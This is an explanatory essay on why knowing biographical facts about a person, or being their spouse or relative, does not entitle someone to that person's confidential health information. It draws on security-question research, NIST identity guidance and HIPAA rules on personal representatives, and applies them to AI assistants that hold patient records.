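# Knowing Facts About a Person and Being Entitled to Their Confidential Information

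## Who is involved when someone asks for another person's information

A duty of confidentiality is an obligation not to pass on information learned about a person in a setting of trust, such as a clinic, a bank or a law office, unless that person agrees or another recognised reason allows it. A request for such information involves three parties. The *subject* is the person the information is about. The *keeper* is the person, institution or AI system that holds the information and must decide whether to disclose it. The *requester* is whoever asks. Often the subject and the requester are the same person, as when a patient phones for her own blood results, and the keeper has little to decide once it is clear who is calling. The difficult cases are those in which someone else asks, such as a husband phoning about his wife or a stranger pretending to be her.

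The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, sets out a well-developed version of the duty in *Confidentiality* (2017, last updated December 2024). The guidance's central rule is that the patient decides. A doctor should ask the patient what she wants to share, with whom and in what circumstances, and should record her wishes. If she refuses to let a particular person know, the doctor may encourage her to reconsider but must then abide by her choice, unless the public interest justifies disclosure, for instance because withholding the information would expose others to a risk of death or serious harm. Doctors must also presume that every adult can make these decisions for herself, and a doctor's disagreement with her choice doesn't prove that she can't.

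The duty of confidentiality covers more than medical records. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing complaints, counts a patient's address, marital status and appointments as confidential, along with the fact that she is a patient. So a receptionist who tells a caller "I'm afraid I can't discuss her treatment" has already disclosed confidential information. Withholding information can also be wrong. The General Medical Council warns that patients may be at risk when the people looking after them lack accurate information. When a patient has lost the capacity to decide, the Council requires doctors to share relevant information with anyone who has the legal power to decide for her.

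### Identity, relationship and entitlement

A keeper who receives a request has to determine who is asking, how that person is related to the subject, and whether that person may have this information.

*Authentication* means establishing who the requester is. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, defines it as a claimant demonstrating that they are an account's holder by proving that they possess and control something tied to the account, such as a cryptographic key. It defines "authorize" separately as "a decision to grant access". A person can be authenticated without being authorized. For example, a hospital porter's valid badge establishes who he is but doesn't entitle him to read patients' files.

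The person asking may also have a relationship with the person the information is about, such as marriage, parenthood, friendship or employment. A keeper of the information can confirm this relationship without knowing much else. For example, a clinic could inspect a couple's marriage certificate and still not know whether the wife wants her husband to read her psychiatric notes.

*Entitlement* is permission to receive particular information, on any ground. The subject may have consented, or the requester may be treating her. The requester may also hold *authority*, which is a power, given by the subject or by law, to act in the subject's place. A person can be entitled without holding authority. For example, the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US federal rule on how health providers, health plans and their contractors may use and disclose health information, provides for relatives and friends who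 help with a patient's care as well as legal representatives.

Every entitlement has a *scope*, meaning the part of the information and the purposes it covers. The General Medical Council gives the example of a doctor who may need to tell a patient's relatives certain things while working out what would benefit the patient, who cannot decide for herself. This does not give the relatives a general right to see her records or to hear about irrelevant past healthcare.

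People confuse the three questions because in everyday life they can often answer all of them at once. A village doctor knows the man at the desk, knows whose husband he is, and remembers his wife saying that he could collect her results. An automated phone line has no such knowledge and must rely on the information a caller can give. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells clinics a phone agent called Amazon Connect Health. AWS's *Agent customization* describes an identity check that clinics can configure for the agent, in which the caller gives a phone number or medical record number, then a date of birth, then a zip code or the last four digits of a Social Security number. AWS says this check comes before any access to health information or services.

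A date of birth and a zip code are *biographical facts*, which are facts about the subject's life that others may learn, like a pet's name or a diagnosis. An *issued secret* is a code or password that the subject or the keeper gave to someone to mark them as permitted. A medical record number doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the clinic issued it, but only to label a file. Passing a check of biographical facts does not even establish that the caller is the patient, and AWS describes the feature as self-service verification "for patients and caregivers".

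### How a language model comes to hold someone's information

A language model gets access to personal information most directly through a *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to work and sets its instructions and data access. In August 2026, Oracle (2026) released a patient portal in the United States whose AI uses a patient's own health record to answer questions such as how their cholesterol has changed over the year. Other deployers use voice agents for phone calls. MUSC Health, a hospital system in South Carolina, has used one for more than 2.2 million calls since 2024, mostly about appointments, and is now extending it to its pharmacy lines. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that the agent can verify a pharmacy caller's identity as a patient and look up the status of a prescription. Amazon says automated identity checks have freed 630 staff hours a week at UC San Diego Health,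 which handles 3.2 million patient interactions a year.

Sometimes the keeper of the information starts the conversation. UC San Diego Health's *First of Its Kind AI Voice Tool Redefines GI Procedure Prep* describes a system that phones patients before a colonoscopy or endoscopy and uses data from their records to give them instructions, including guidance on their medication. The question of who has answered the phone then arises before anyone has asked for anything. The person talking to the model may also be a professional. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a link that lets clinicians consult patient records inside OpenAI's product for healthcare organisations. In all these deployments, the subject gave her information to a clinic, and the clinic passed it to the model. Whoever is legally responsible for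 a mistake, the model gives or withholds the information during the conversation.

Stored memory is another route. The consumer version of ChatGPT lets users in the United States connect their own medical records. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the synced records do not create memories directly, but conversations that draw on them can. These memories are notes the system keeps to personalise later chats. OpenAI intends the connection for the user's own records and advises anyone who wants to explore another person's information to use a separate account, or a separate project whose memory stays inside it. Otherwise, details a daughter types in about her mother's illness could be stored among the daughter's own notes and surface months later in an unrelated conversation.

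That later conversation may not be with the daughter. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user and found that family members, friends, co-workers and even strangers who split a subscription can reach the same account and its history. In one case, two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but the sessions shared a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them.

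The same review covers mail, messages, calendars and files. A person who connects a mailbox to an assistant gives it everything friends and relatives have written there about themselves and each other. Unlike a clinic's patient, who knows the clinic keeps a file on her, those people never dealt with the assistant and may not know it exists. Chen and colleagues class them as "non-users", people whom the information is about but who take no part in the conversation.

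### When the user brings the information

Most health conversations with chatbots involve no record. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Many ask about somebody else. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. Among those about symptoms or living with a condition, one in seven concerned another person, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner.

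Suppose a woman types that her father, who is 78, has started a new blood-pressure tablet and feels dizzy when he stands up. The model has no information about the father except what she typed. It can explain that such tablets often cause dizziness on standing, describe the signs that would make the matter urgent, and suggest what to ask the pharmacist. If she lists the medicines in his bathroom cabinet, she may even learn something new about him, such as that one of them treats Parkinson's disease. But the model would be drawing on general knowledge of the drug, not on anything the father or his doctor had confided to it. The model doesn't need proof that she is his daughter, because it holds no confidential information about him and refusing on grounds of confidentiality would protect nobody.

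The General Medical Council similarly tells doctors not to refuse to hear a relative's worries on grounds of confidentiality, since listening is no breach. But it warns that a doctor can accidentally disclose information by confirming or denying what the relative believes about the patient's health. The same risk arises when a language model has its own source of information about the person. If the father's clinic runs the assistant and the daughter remarks that he takes the new tablet for his heart, answering "yes" discloses part of his medical record. An ordinary chatbot can also disclose information this way if the father used the account before her and the system stored information from that use. The risk depends on whether the answer draws on the user's own words and general knowledge, or on information the model has about the father from elsewhere.

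### Dana and the four requests

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant with access to its patients' records. One patient, Dana, is an adult who can make her own decisions. The assistant receives four requests for her information.

1. A stranger has bought Dana's data. He knows her date of birth, her last three addresses, her dog's name and two of her diagnoses, and he asks for her record.
2. Dana's husband asks for her full record. He really is her husband, and he holds no authority to act for her.
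3. The same husband has just brought Dana home from surgery. He asks which medicine she takes tonight.
4. A former colleague asks about Dana's treatment. She knows little about Dana's life and would have to guess at her birthday. But Dana signed a document that made her Dana's health-care agent, the person with power to make medical decisions on her behalf, and the power is already in force.

(Many such documents take effect only when the signer can no longer decide for herself. Dana's took effect when she signed it.)

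These descriptions give the actual facts, but the assistant knows less. On the phone, the stranger will presumably claim to be Dana or her husband, and the colleague will need some way to show that the document exists.

The husband and the stranger know the most about Dana, and the colleague knows the least. The husband is the closest to her, the colleague is much less close, and the stranger is not close to her at all. Only the colleague has any power to act for her. The husband appears twice because his marriage and his knowledge of Dana are the same in both requests. If the right answers to him differ, the difference has to come from what he asks for and why he needs it.

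### The argument

The case for keeping knowledge, relationship and entitlement apart comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

- **Premise 1.** Biographical facts show at most acquaintance or relationship.
- **Premise 2.** Relationship does not by itself give entitlement.
- **Conclusion.** Biographical facts do not settle whether to disclose.

If reciting facts about Dana shows at most that a requester is close to her, and being close to her doesn't settle whether he may see her record, then reciting the facts doesn't settle it either. If marriage or kinship isn't enough, neither is acquaintance, which is a weaker tie.

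Premise 1 would be false if there were biographical facts that only an entitled person could know. It does not cover issued secrets, such as a code Dana gives her sister so that the clinic will talk to her. Unlike a birthday, the code signals Dana's permission. Premise 2 would be false if some relationship were enough on its own to entitle a person to the information, for example if every spouse had a right to read the other's file. The words "by itself" allow a relationship to count together with something else, such as Dana's wishes or her recent return home from an operation.

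Biographical facts can still be evidence, since a caller who gets Dana's date of birth wrong gives the clinic a reason to doubt that she is Dana. The conclusion is only that knowing such facts is not enough for disclosure, so a keeper should not stop asking after hearing enough correct answers. Whether a requester must know them is a separate question. If the clinic quizzed the former colleague on Dana's life, it would turn away the one person Dana appointed.

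## What knowing facts about a person can prove

According to Premise 1, knowing biographical facts about a person shows at most an acquaintance or relationship with them. But for more than a century, banks and other keepers of confidential information have assumed that someone who can answer questions about a customer's life is probably the customer. Security engineers call such checks *knowledge-based authentication*.

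In the static form, the customer and the keeper agree on the answers in advance. William Hayden, a Baltimore banker, described an early version in 1906. His bank's signature cards had spaces for a new customer's birthplace, age and mother's maiden name, and Hayden valued the maiden name because people outside the family rarely knew it. He also remarked that outsiders rarely tried to withdraw a customer's money. The question was therefore weakest against relatives, the people most likely to try, because a relative such as a brother would usually know the answer.

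In the dynamic form, the keeper or a company it hires writes the questions from credit reports, marketing data or past transactions, so the customer doesn't have to set anything up. For example, a caller may have to pick which of four streets the customer once lived on. Callers get little time and few attempts, to stop them from looking up the answers.

Static questions are reliable only if the people who know the customer well won't impersonate her and everyone else lacks the answers. Dynamic questions are reliable only if strangers can't get at the databases, yet companies buy and sell some of the same data. With both kinds, the keeper has to check answers against a record held somewhere, and a thief may copy that record.

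### How often other people knew the answers

In March 2008, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! relied on personal questions to let users reset forgotten email passwords. For *It's no secret* (2009), Schechter, Brush and Egelman asked volunteers the four companies' questions, then asked people the volunteers knew to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the volunteers would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reported that trusted partners guessed right 28% of the time on the questions from Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service. These numbers are rough because the study was small. *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* reported that it included 130 people, and Science 2.0 reported that the 17% figure came from the acquaintances of only 32 email users.

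People closer to the user seem to have guessed better, which still fits premise 1, so a right answer is some evidence of closeness. But it is a poor test, because even the trusted partners were wrong nearly three times in four. A clinic that relied on such questions would turn away many people who are close to the patient. It would also turn away some patients, since the volunteers forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

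An attacker who did not know a volunteer would have got 13% of the answers right by trying the other volunteers' five most popular answers, although Schechter and colleagues put this down partly to the volunteers living in the same area.

Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, studied this kind of blind guessing on a much larger scale, using hundreds of millions of answers that Google users had registered and about 11 million attempts to recover an account in 2013. *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015) reports from this study that a single guess, "pizza", would match 19.7% of English-speaking users' answers about their favourite food. Ten guesses would find the city of birth of 39% of Korean-speaking users. An attacker can learn which answers are popular without Google's data. The researchers paid $100 to have 1,000 people answer two of the questions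 through a crowdsourcing service, which took less than a day. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* reports that the resulting list was very effective for guessing.

Harder questions did not solve the problem. Every frequent-flyer number should be different, yet one guess would have matched 4.2% of English-speaking users' answers, because many users had made something up. Some told Bonneau and colleagues that they had lied to make the answer harder to guess, but they tended to choose the same lies. The lies were also hard to remember, and only 9% of users could give their frequent-flyer answer when they needed it. Across all questions, 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answer, while more than 80% succeeded with a code sent by text message.

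Bursztein and Caron also calculated the effect of asking a second question, although Google never asked for two. With ten guesses, an attacker has a 6.9% chance of finding a user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of finding their father's middle name, but only a 1% chance of finding both. Genuine users recall both answers just 59% of the time. The 1% comes from multiplying the two chances, which is reasonable for an attacker who guesses without knowing the user. But Dana's sister knows both where Dana was born and their father's middle name, so a second question barely slows her down.

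An attacker who picks a particular victim can also research the answers to their security questions. In 2008 someone took over the Yahoo! account of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president. Bonneau and colleagues list her security questions as her date of birth and where she met her spouse. According to CIO, the student accused of the break-in said his online research had taken less than an hour. *What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, 2010) cites an earlier study that used marriage and birth records to find 30% of people's mothers' maiden names.

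All of these experiments are dated. Schechter and colleagues studied email as it worked in 2008, and Google had already made security questions a last resort by the time Bonneau and colleagues published. Bonneau's group concluded that it was "next to impossible" to find questions that are both secure and memorable, and that keepers of confidential information should use such questions only alongside other signals.

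### The current US standard

NIST stopped recognising security questions as a way to log in before it wrote its current guidelines. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that such questions often rely on information "that is private but not secret". Dana's diagnoses fit this description, since she would not want strangers to read them, but her husband, her pharmacist and her insurer all know them. NIST adds that people give the same answers to many websites, so a breach at one exposes the others. It also notes that a keeper often has to store the answers in readable form instead of scrambling them like passwords, because a customer may write "Central High" one year and "Central High School" the next.

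In the current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, the volume on establishing who someone is states that knowledge-based verification "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification" (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). It accepts other methods, none of which depends on knowing anything about the applicant's life. An applicant can return a code that the service has sent, log in to an existing account such as an online bank account, report the amount of a tiny deposit, or let the service compare their face with the photograph on a document.

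The guidelines set requirements for US federal agencies, and other organisations may follow them voluntarily. They therefore do not prohibit a private clinic from using a phone agent that asks for a birth date and a zip code, as AWS's agent can. The definition of knowledge-based verification also allows for asking such questions to find the right file. For example, a clinic with three patients called Dana Miller needs a birth date to tell them apart. The clinic begins knowledge-based verification when it treats the correct date as proof that the caller is Dana.

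A keeper can also reveal information by telling people which of their answers are right or wrong. Temoshok and colleagues require services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from learning which of their details were correct, because criminals use that feedback to remove errors from stolen data. If a phone agent says "that zip code doesn't match", a caller with two old addresses for Dana learns which one to discard.

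The guidelines let someone without the usual documents bring an "applicant reference", a person who vouches for their identity. The service must first verify the reference's own identity, to at least the level it requires for the applicant, and record how the two are related. The reference's knowledge then counts as testimony from an identified person. A caller who recites facts about Dana has not been through this check.

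### From a right answer to a genuine spouse

A keeper might accept all this and still think a quiz is better than nothing. How much it helps depends on how many impostors can pass it.

Suppose 1,000 people phone a clinic, each claiming to be a patient's spouse, and 20% of them are telling the truth. The clinic asks each caller a few questions about the patient, which 95% of genuine spouses and 5% of impostors pass. That means 190 of the 200 genuine spouses pass, along with 40 of the 800 impostors. So 190 of the 230 callers who pass are genuine, or about 83%.

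The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds after a piece of evidence as the odds before it multiplied by a ratio:

odds that a caller who passed is genuine = odds before the quiz × (share of genuine spouses who pass ÷ share of impostors who pass)

The odds before the quiz are 1 to 4, and the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. Multiplying them gives odds of 19 to 4 after a pass, which is again a probability of about 83%. The ratio measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence. A ratio of 19 is strong evidence, whereas a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

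Impostors who have bought or stolen the patient's data lower the ratio. Suppose they pass as often as a real spouse does, 95% of the time, while other impostors still pass 5% of the time.

| Share of impostors who hold the patient's data | Impostors who pass | Genuine spouses who pass | Chance that a caller who passes is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 190 | 83% |
| A quarter | 220 | 190 | 46% |
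| Half | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| All | 760 | 190 | 20% |

Even if only a quarter of the impostors have the data, a caller who passes the quiz is more likely to be an impostor than a spouse. If all of them have it, passing does not change the odds that the caller is an impostor.

Adding questions to the quiz can't raise the chance that a successful caller is genuine above 50% in the second row, where there are 200 genuine spouses and 200 impostors who hold the data. Extra questions will remove nearly all of the impostors who are guessing, but they remove the impostors who hold the data no faster than they remove the spouses.

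The 20% figure may well be far too low, and most people who tell a clinic they are a patient's husband may well be telling the truth. If 80% of callers were genuine and no impostor held any of the patient's data, about 99% of those who passed the quiz would be genuine. If every impostor held the data, the figure would stay at 80%. The clinic would still be right about most callers because most are honest, but the quiz would have contributed nothing. The proportion of honest callers can also fall quickly, for instance if someone sets a machine to phone the clinic with a list of stolen records.

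Google's figures show that the bottom row of the table is realistic. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared how often hijackers and genuine users passed the extra checks Google makes when a login looks suspicious. Some hijackers were phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords, and often other details, into a fake page. One check asked where the user had last logged in, which is a dynamic question because Google takes the answer from its own logs. Phishers passed it 90% of the time, compared with about 77% for genuine users on an unfamiliar device or network.

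That gap arose partly because more of the genuine users skipped the question or gave up. Among those who answered, about 92% of the phishers and 89% of the genuine users were right, a difference within the margin of error. The ratio in Bayes' rule was therefore close to 1, so Google could infer almost nothing from a right answer about who had given it.

Old-fashioned security questions did better in the same study, with phishers passing only 7% of them. Doerfler and colleagues attribute this to victims not remembering the answers well enough to give them away. Genuine users passed only 48% of the time on unfamiliar devices, and 22% of the time when trying to recover an account. These logins date from 2017 and 2018, and none involved someone pretending to be a spouse. But a clinic that quizzes callers faces the same choice, because questions hard enough to stop people who merely hold the data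 also shut out callers who are entitled to the information.

An impostor can also be someone Dana knows. Her grown-up son, her former husband and an old flatmate could all pass a quiz about her, and so could an abusive partner. Schneier on Security's *Intimate Partner Threat* (2018) describes such a partner as someone who "knows or can guess at intimate details about your life". Passing shows that the caller is one of the people who can get the answers, a group that includes relatives, friends, former friends and anyone with the right file. Premise 1 is therefore, if anything, too generous, because the stranger who bought Dana's data could pass without being acquainted with her.

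The strongest counterexample to the premise would be a fact that only one other person could know. For example, Dana and her husband might have chosen a name for a child they never had and told nobody. A man who could recite it would almost certainly be her husband. But the clinic could not check his answer unless Dana had told the clinic the name too. If she mentioned it to a nurse in passing, his answer shows only that he is close to her, which premise 1 allows. It leaves open whether even a genuine husband may read her record. If she told the clinic to speak to anyone who gives that name, his answer does show permission, but only because of her instruction, and any other word would have worked as well.

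### Secrets that someone hands over

Suppose that when Dana goes into hospital, the ward gives her a six-digit code to pass on to anyone who is allowed to phone for news. Such a code is an issued secret. Dana gives it to her sister. When her sister phones and reads out the code, the nurse learns that Dana probably chose this caller, which no number of facts about Dana's childhood could show.

The code can do this because, unless something has gone wrong, people can get it only from Dana. The ward made it up, so nobody can find it in a school yearbook or work it out from her life. Dozens of people knew her birthday before she ever met the ward staff, and none of them learned it because she wanted them to hear about her operation. Her decision to share the code gives permission, and having the code is evidence that she made that decision.

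A good issued secret is also hard to guess. One kind is what NIST calls a *look-up secret*, a code that a service gives a user on a card or list, for example to get back into an account after losing a phone. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service must generate these codes at random, make them at least six digits long and accept each one only once. A single guess at six random digits succeeds one time in a million, compared with about one time in five for "pizza".

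An issued secret differs from a biographical fact in its history and purpose, so the same words can be either. If Dana chooses her dog's name as the password for her ward, the name becomes an issued secret, though a bad one, because her neighbours know it too. The Google users who made up a frequent-flyer number were also trying to turn a biographical question into a password. They failed because they picked the same numbers as other people and then forgot them.

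Holding a secret that an organization issued doesn't give someone permission to use it. NIST notes that people often share the devices they use to log in, such as a family phone that receives one-time codes. Suppose Dana's clinic texts a login code to the phone she shares with her husband, and he reads it. He can now open her account with a genuine code, but the clinic sent it for Dana to use, and she never gave it to him.

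People may also share their codes. Dana's sister may pass hers to a worried cousin, and because the code is not linked to a name, a nurse who hears the right six digits cannot tell that Dana did not choose the cousin. A ward can reduce the problem by giving each relative a different code and recording who has which, or by also asking for the caller's name, although a name is easy to supply. An online service can make each code work only once, but on a ward, a relative who phones every evening for a week would then need seven codes.

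Thieves also get hold of codes. NIST states that look-up secrets are not resistant to phishing, since an attacker can talk a user into reading one out. Text-message codes have the same weakness. In the Google study, Doerfler and colleagues found that they stopped 96% of phishing attempts but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person, which is still far better than asking where someone last logged in. NIST advises services that issue look-up secrets to have a way to cancel lost or stolen ones. A hospital ward also needs a way to cancel codes because patients' wishes change. If Dana quarrels with her sister, the code her sister holds no longer shows what Dana wants, and somebody has to tell the nurse.

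A code also doesn't show how much Dana agreed to share. She may have wanted her sister to hear only whether the operation went well and when she can come home. But her sister would give the same six digits to ask for the biopsy result, or for Dana's psychiatric history from ten years ago. When the ward issues the code, it can agree with Dana what the code covers and note that in her file. Otherwise the nurse or phone agent has to guess what Dana had in mind.

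## Why a genuine spouse, parent or sibling may have no right to the record

Suppose Dana's husband comes to the clinic with his passport and a certified copy of their marriage certificate. The receptionist doesn't need to quiz him, because he has proved who he is and that he is married to Dana. He asks for a copy of her full record.

According to premise 2, a husband's marriage does not by itself entitle him to the record. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, part of US health law, is a fair test of that premise because it covers relatives at some length. If husbands, mothers and brothers had a general right to read a patient's record, we would expect to find it there.

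### Whom the rule binds

The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) administers the rule. Its open letter, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025), lists the organisations that must follow the rule: health plans, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. HHS calls these *covered entities*. Their *business associates*, the contractors that handle patient information for them, must follow the rule too. A provider is covered only if it sends certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically, so a therapist who takes only cash may fall outside the rule.

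The rules are the same whether a receptionist or a language model answers the request. A clinic that uses an assistant to handle its patients' records is responsible for what the assistant discloses. A company that runs the assistant on the clinic's behalf is ordinarily a business associate, just as the vendor of a patient portal is. The same applies to an insurer's chatbot.

Most consumer chatbots fall outside the rule because the company behind them works for the user, not for a clinic or an insurer. The law firm Katten's *HHS Proposes Significant Changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, written when HHS first proposed to define health apps in 2021, says that a "personal health application" does not act for a covered entity and so has no privacy or security obligations under HIPAA. HHS has since adopted a definition, which *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) summarises as consumer-directed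 apps that no covered entity or business associate manages.

So HIPAA can protect Dana's record at the clinic without protecting the copy she connects to a chatbot at home. If her husband opens her chatbot account and asks about her diagnoses, HIPAA doesn't govern what the chatbot may tell him, although other privacy laws and the company's promises might.

The rule is also about to change. HHS published amendments on 19 November 2026 that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Pennic adds that covered entities then have another 180 days to comply. Until 19 January the older text applies, without most of the 2024 changes on reproductive health care. A federal court in Texas struck those down in June 2025, according to HHS's *Regulatory Initiatives*.

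### Who may act for an adult

The strongest claim anyone but the patient can have to a record comes from section 164.502(g) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers the *personal representative*, a person whom other law empowers to make health care decisions for the patient. HHS explains in its guidance that a clinic must generally treat this person as the patient. The representative can read the record, get a list of certain disclosures the clinic has made from it, and authorise somebody else to see it. The clinic can refuse only in a few situations, such as when it suspects abuse.

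For adults, HHS gives these examples:

- a person who holds a health care power of attorney
- a legal guardian whom a court has appointed
- a person who holds a general or durable power of attorney that includes health care decisions.

The list does not include husbands, mothers or brothers. Dana's former colleague qualifies because Dana signed a health care power of attorney naming the colleague, and it is already in force. Dana's husband does not currently qualify. Dana's mother could probably read all of Dana's records when Dana was nine, but that right came from her power to make decisions for a child, and it ended when Dana became an adult. Dana's brother may have a pressing reason to ask, since a disease that runs in the family could also affect him, but that does not give him the power to act for Dana.

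A power of attorney over Dana's bank accounts would not make its holder her personal representative, because it includes no power over her health care. A health care power of attorney that takes effect only when Dana can no longer decide for herself would not make its holder her personal representative until then.

The rule doesn't rank relatives by closeness. To find out who may decide for a patient, a clinic has to look to state law, or in some cases to tribal or military law. Tying access to decisions makes sense, because someone who has to choose whether Dana should have an operation can't choose well without knowing what is wrong with her, while someone with no say in the matter doesn't need her record for that purpose. Relying on state law also means that two married couples can get different answers because they live in different states.

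The same reasoning limits what a representative may see. HHS gives the example of a person whose power of attorney covers only one treatment, such as artificial life support. That person counts as the patient's representative only for information relevant to that treatment decision, and the clinic should not let them authorise the use of the patient's information for marketing. If Dana had given her colleague this kind of power, the colleague would be a genuine representative but still could not see most of the record. She could presumably learn how likely Dana was to recover from a stroke, but not what Dana had told a marriage counsellor ten years earlier.

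A simple way for Dana's husband to get the full record is for Dana to agree. HHS's *Under HIPAA, when can a family member of an individual access the individual's PHI* (PHI is protected health information) describes two ways for a patient to arrange this. She can sign a written request that names her husband and says where to send the copy, and the clinic must then send it, except in limited circumstances. Since a court decision in January 2020, that duty has covered only electronic copies of electronic health records. Or she can sign an authorisation, which allows the clinic to disclose the record but doesn't require it to. A friend or neighbour could get the record the same way, so her husband's entitlement would come from Dana's signature, not from the marriage.

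### Who may act for a dead person

After a patient's death, the personal representative is whoever has legal power to act for the dead person or the estate. HHS's examples are an executor, an administrator, and a next of kin or other relative "if relevant law provides authority". Unlike the representative of a living adult, this person need never have had power over the patient's health care.

Suppose Dana dies, having named a cousin as executor in her will. Her colleague's health care power generally ends with her death. The cousin, who may not have spoken to Dana for years, now has a right to all the health information that is relevant to settling the estate, such as the records behind a disputed hospital bill. Dana's brother is still her brother, and he has a right to the record only if state law gives him one. In a single day the right to see Dana's information has passed from one person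 to another, while everyone's relationship to her and knowledge of her stayed the same. (The rule stops applying to a person's health information 50 years after their death.)

### When marriage does bring authority

A spouse sometimes qualifies as the patient's personal representative because of the marriage. HHS states in its guidance on marriage that a covered entity must recognise a spouse in this role if the state gives lawfully married spouses the power to make health care decisions for each other. This applies regardless of the spouses' sex, and it includes marriages from other countries that at least one US jurisdiction would recognise.

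State laws of this kind usually apply only to patients who cannot decide for themselves. Many states have *surrogate* laws, which name the people who may decide for such a patient if she has appointed nobody. The spouse usually comes first, ahead of adult children, parents and siblings. Suppose Dana had never signed the document for her colleague, and a car crash left her unconscious in a state with such a law. Her husband would become her personal representative, and the hospital would have to let him see what he needed to decide about her treatment. His power would end once she could decide for herself again.

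Before giving Dana's husband access while she was unconscious, the hospital had to know that she could not make decisions, that she had appointed nobody else, and that the state's law puts spouses first. The marriage certificate shows none of this. A sceptic about premise 2 could say that the example still concedes the point, because in that state the husband gets access only because he is her husband. This is partly right, since nobody had to choose him. But if the certificate were enough, he would also have had access the day before the crash.

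Premise 2 would be false as a description of the law in a state that gave each spouse a standing power over the other's health care, even while the other was able to decide. HHS's guidance is broad enough to cover such a law, so clinics in that state would have to treat proof of marriage as proof of authority. The husband's right would still depend on a choice the legislature had made and could reverse.

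Couples who never married show the opposite problem. A woman who has lived with her partner for thirty years may know more about his health than most wives know about their husbands'. Under a surrogate law that lists only spouses and blood relatives, she would have no power to decide for him, though a sister he hasn't seen since childhood might have it. If he signs a health care power of attorney naming his partner, she becomes his representative on the same terms as Dana's colleague.

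### Parents and their children

Parents are the hardest case for premise 2, because being a child's parent is usually enough. For an unemancipated minor (one the law does not yet treat as an adult), the personal representative is a parent, guardian or other person acting in a parent's place, if the law gives that person power to make health care decisions for the child. A grandmother raising her grandson may qualify, while a stepfather who lives with the boy, drives him to every appointment and knows all his allergies may not if state law gives him no such power.

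HHS describes three situations in which a parent is not the child's representative for a particular piece of care:

- **The child can consent alone.** State law lets the child obtain the service without a parent's consent, and the child consents. For example, a state may let an adolescent get mental health treatment on her own.
- **Someone else decides.** A court makes the decision, or the law authorises another person to make it. For example, a judge may give another adult the power to decide about a child's treatment.
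- **The parent agrees to confidentiality.** A doctor asks the parent of a 16-year-old whether she can talk to him privately about a medical condition, and the parent says yes.

These exceptions all follow from HHS's reasoning that a parent who does not control a decision about care does not control the information about that care either. The parent remains the representative for everything else, so a mother might be able to read about her daughter's asthma and broken wrist but not about her therapy. If the parent has agreed that the child can see a doctor confidentially, the terms of that agreement determine how much of that doctor's information the parent can still see.

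State law can override this in either direction. If it expressly allows or requires a clinic to tell parents about some kind of care, the clinic may tell them even when they are not the child's representatives, and if it forbids disclosure, the clinic may not. When state law doesn't address the matter and a parent is not the representative, a licensed health care professional must use professional judgment to decide whether the clinic grants or refuses access. A clinic's AI phone agent would therefore have to pass such a request to a member of staff, however much information it had about the family.

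The Office for Civil Rights sent its letter in December 2025 because it had learned that some providers were giving parents less access than the rule requires. Some, for example, may have been demanding a child's permission when no law required it. In one of the letter's two cases, a 16-year-old consents to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection in a state that allows this without a parent's consent. Depending on state law, the provider might be able to withhold information about that treatment from the parent, but not the rest of the record. In the other, a 13-year-old lives in a state where nobody under 15 can receive health care without a parent's consent. The provider can't require the 13-year-old's authorisation before giving the parent access.

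Under the letter, a provider must also change any default portal settings that shut out parents who have a right to the record, or get its vendor to change them. This rules out closing every teenager's account to parents at a certain birthday, which would be an easy way to protect teenagers' privacy. The Office has made parental access an enforcement priority and says it will use civil money penalties.

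A provider could also make the opposite mistake and show parents everything. In the case of the 16-year-old, the portal has to separate one course of treatment from the rest of the record, and the clinic has to check whether the infection also appears in the list of prescriptions or on a bill. An AI assistant answering a parent would have to take the same care, because a complete answer to "Is he taking anything at the moment?" could include the antibiotic.

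*DoD restores parental access to teens' medical records* (Kime, 2026) reports that, from 18 November 2026, dependent children aged 13 to 18 can log in to MHS Genesis, the US military health system's portal, and give their parents permission to view their records. The parent of an 18-year-old, who is an adult in most states, needs exactly that permission. For a 13-year-old, whether the arrangement is sound depends on which law governs his care, and HHS lists military law among the kinds that can settle the matter. If the applicable law already makes his mother his representative, her right to his record doesn't depend on his permission, and a portal that requires it may be keeping her out unlawfully. If the law leaves the decision about some care to him, he can use the portal to give her a permission she would otherwise lack.

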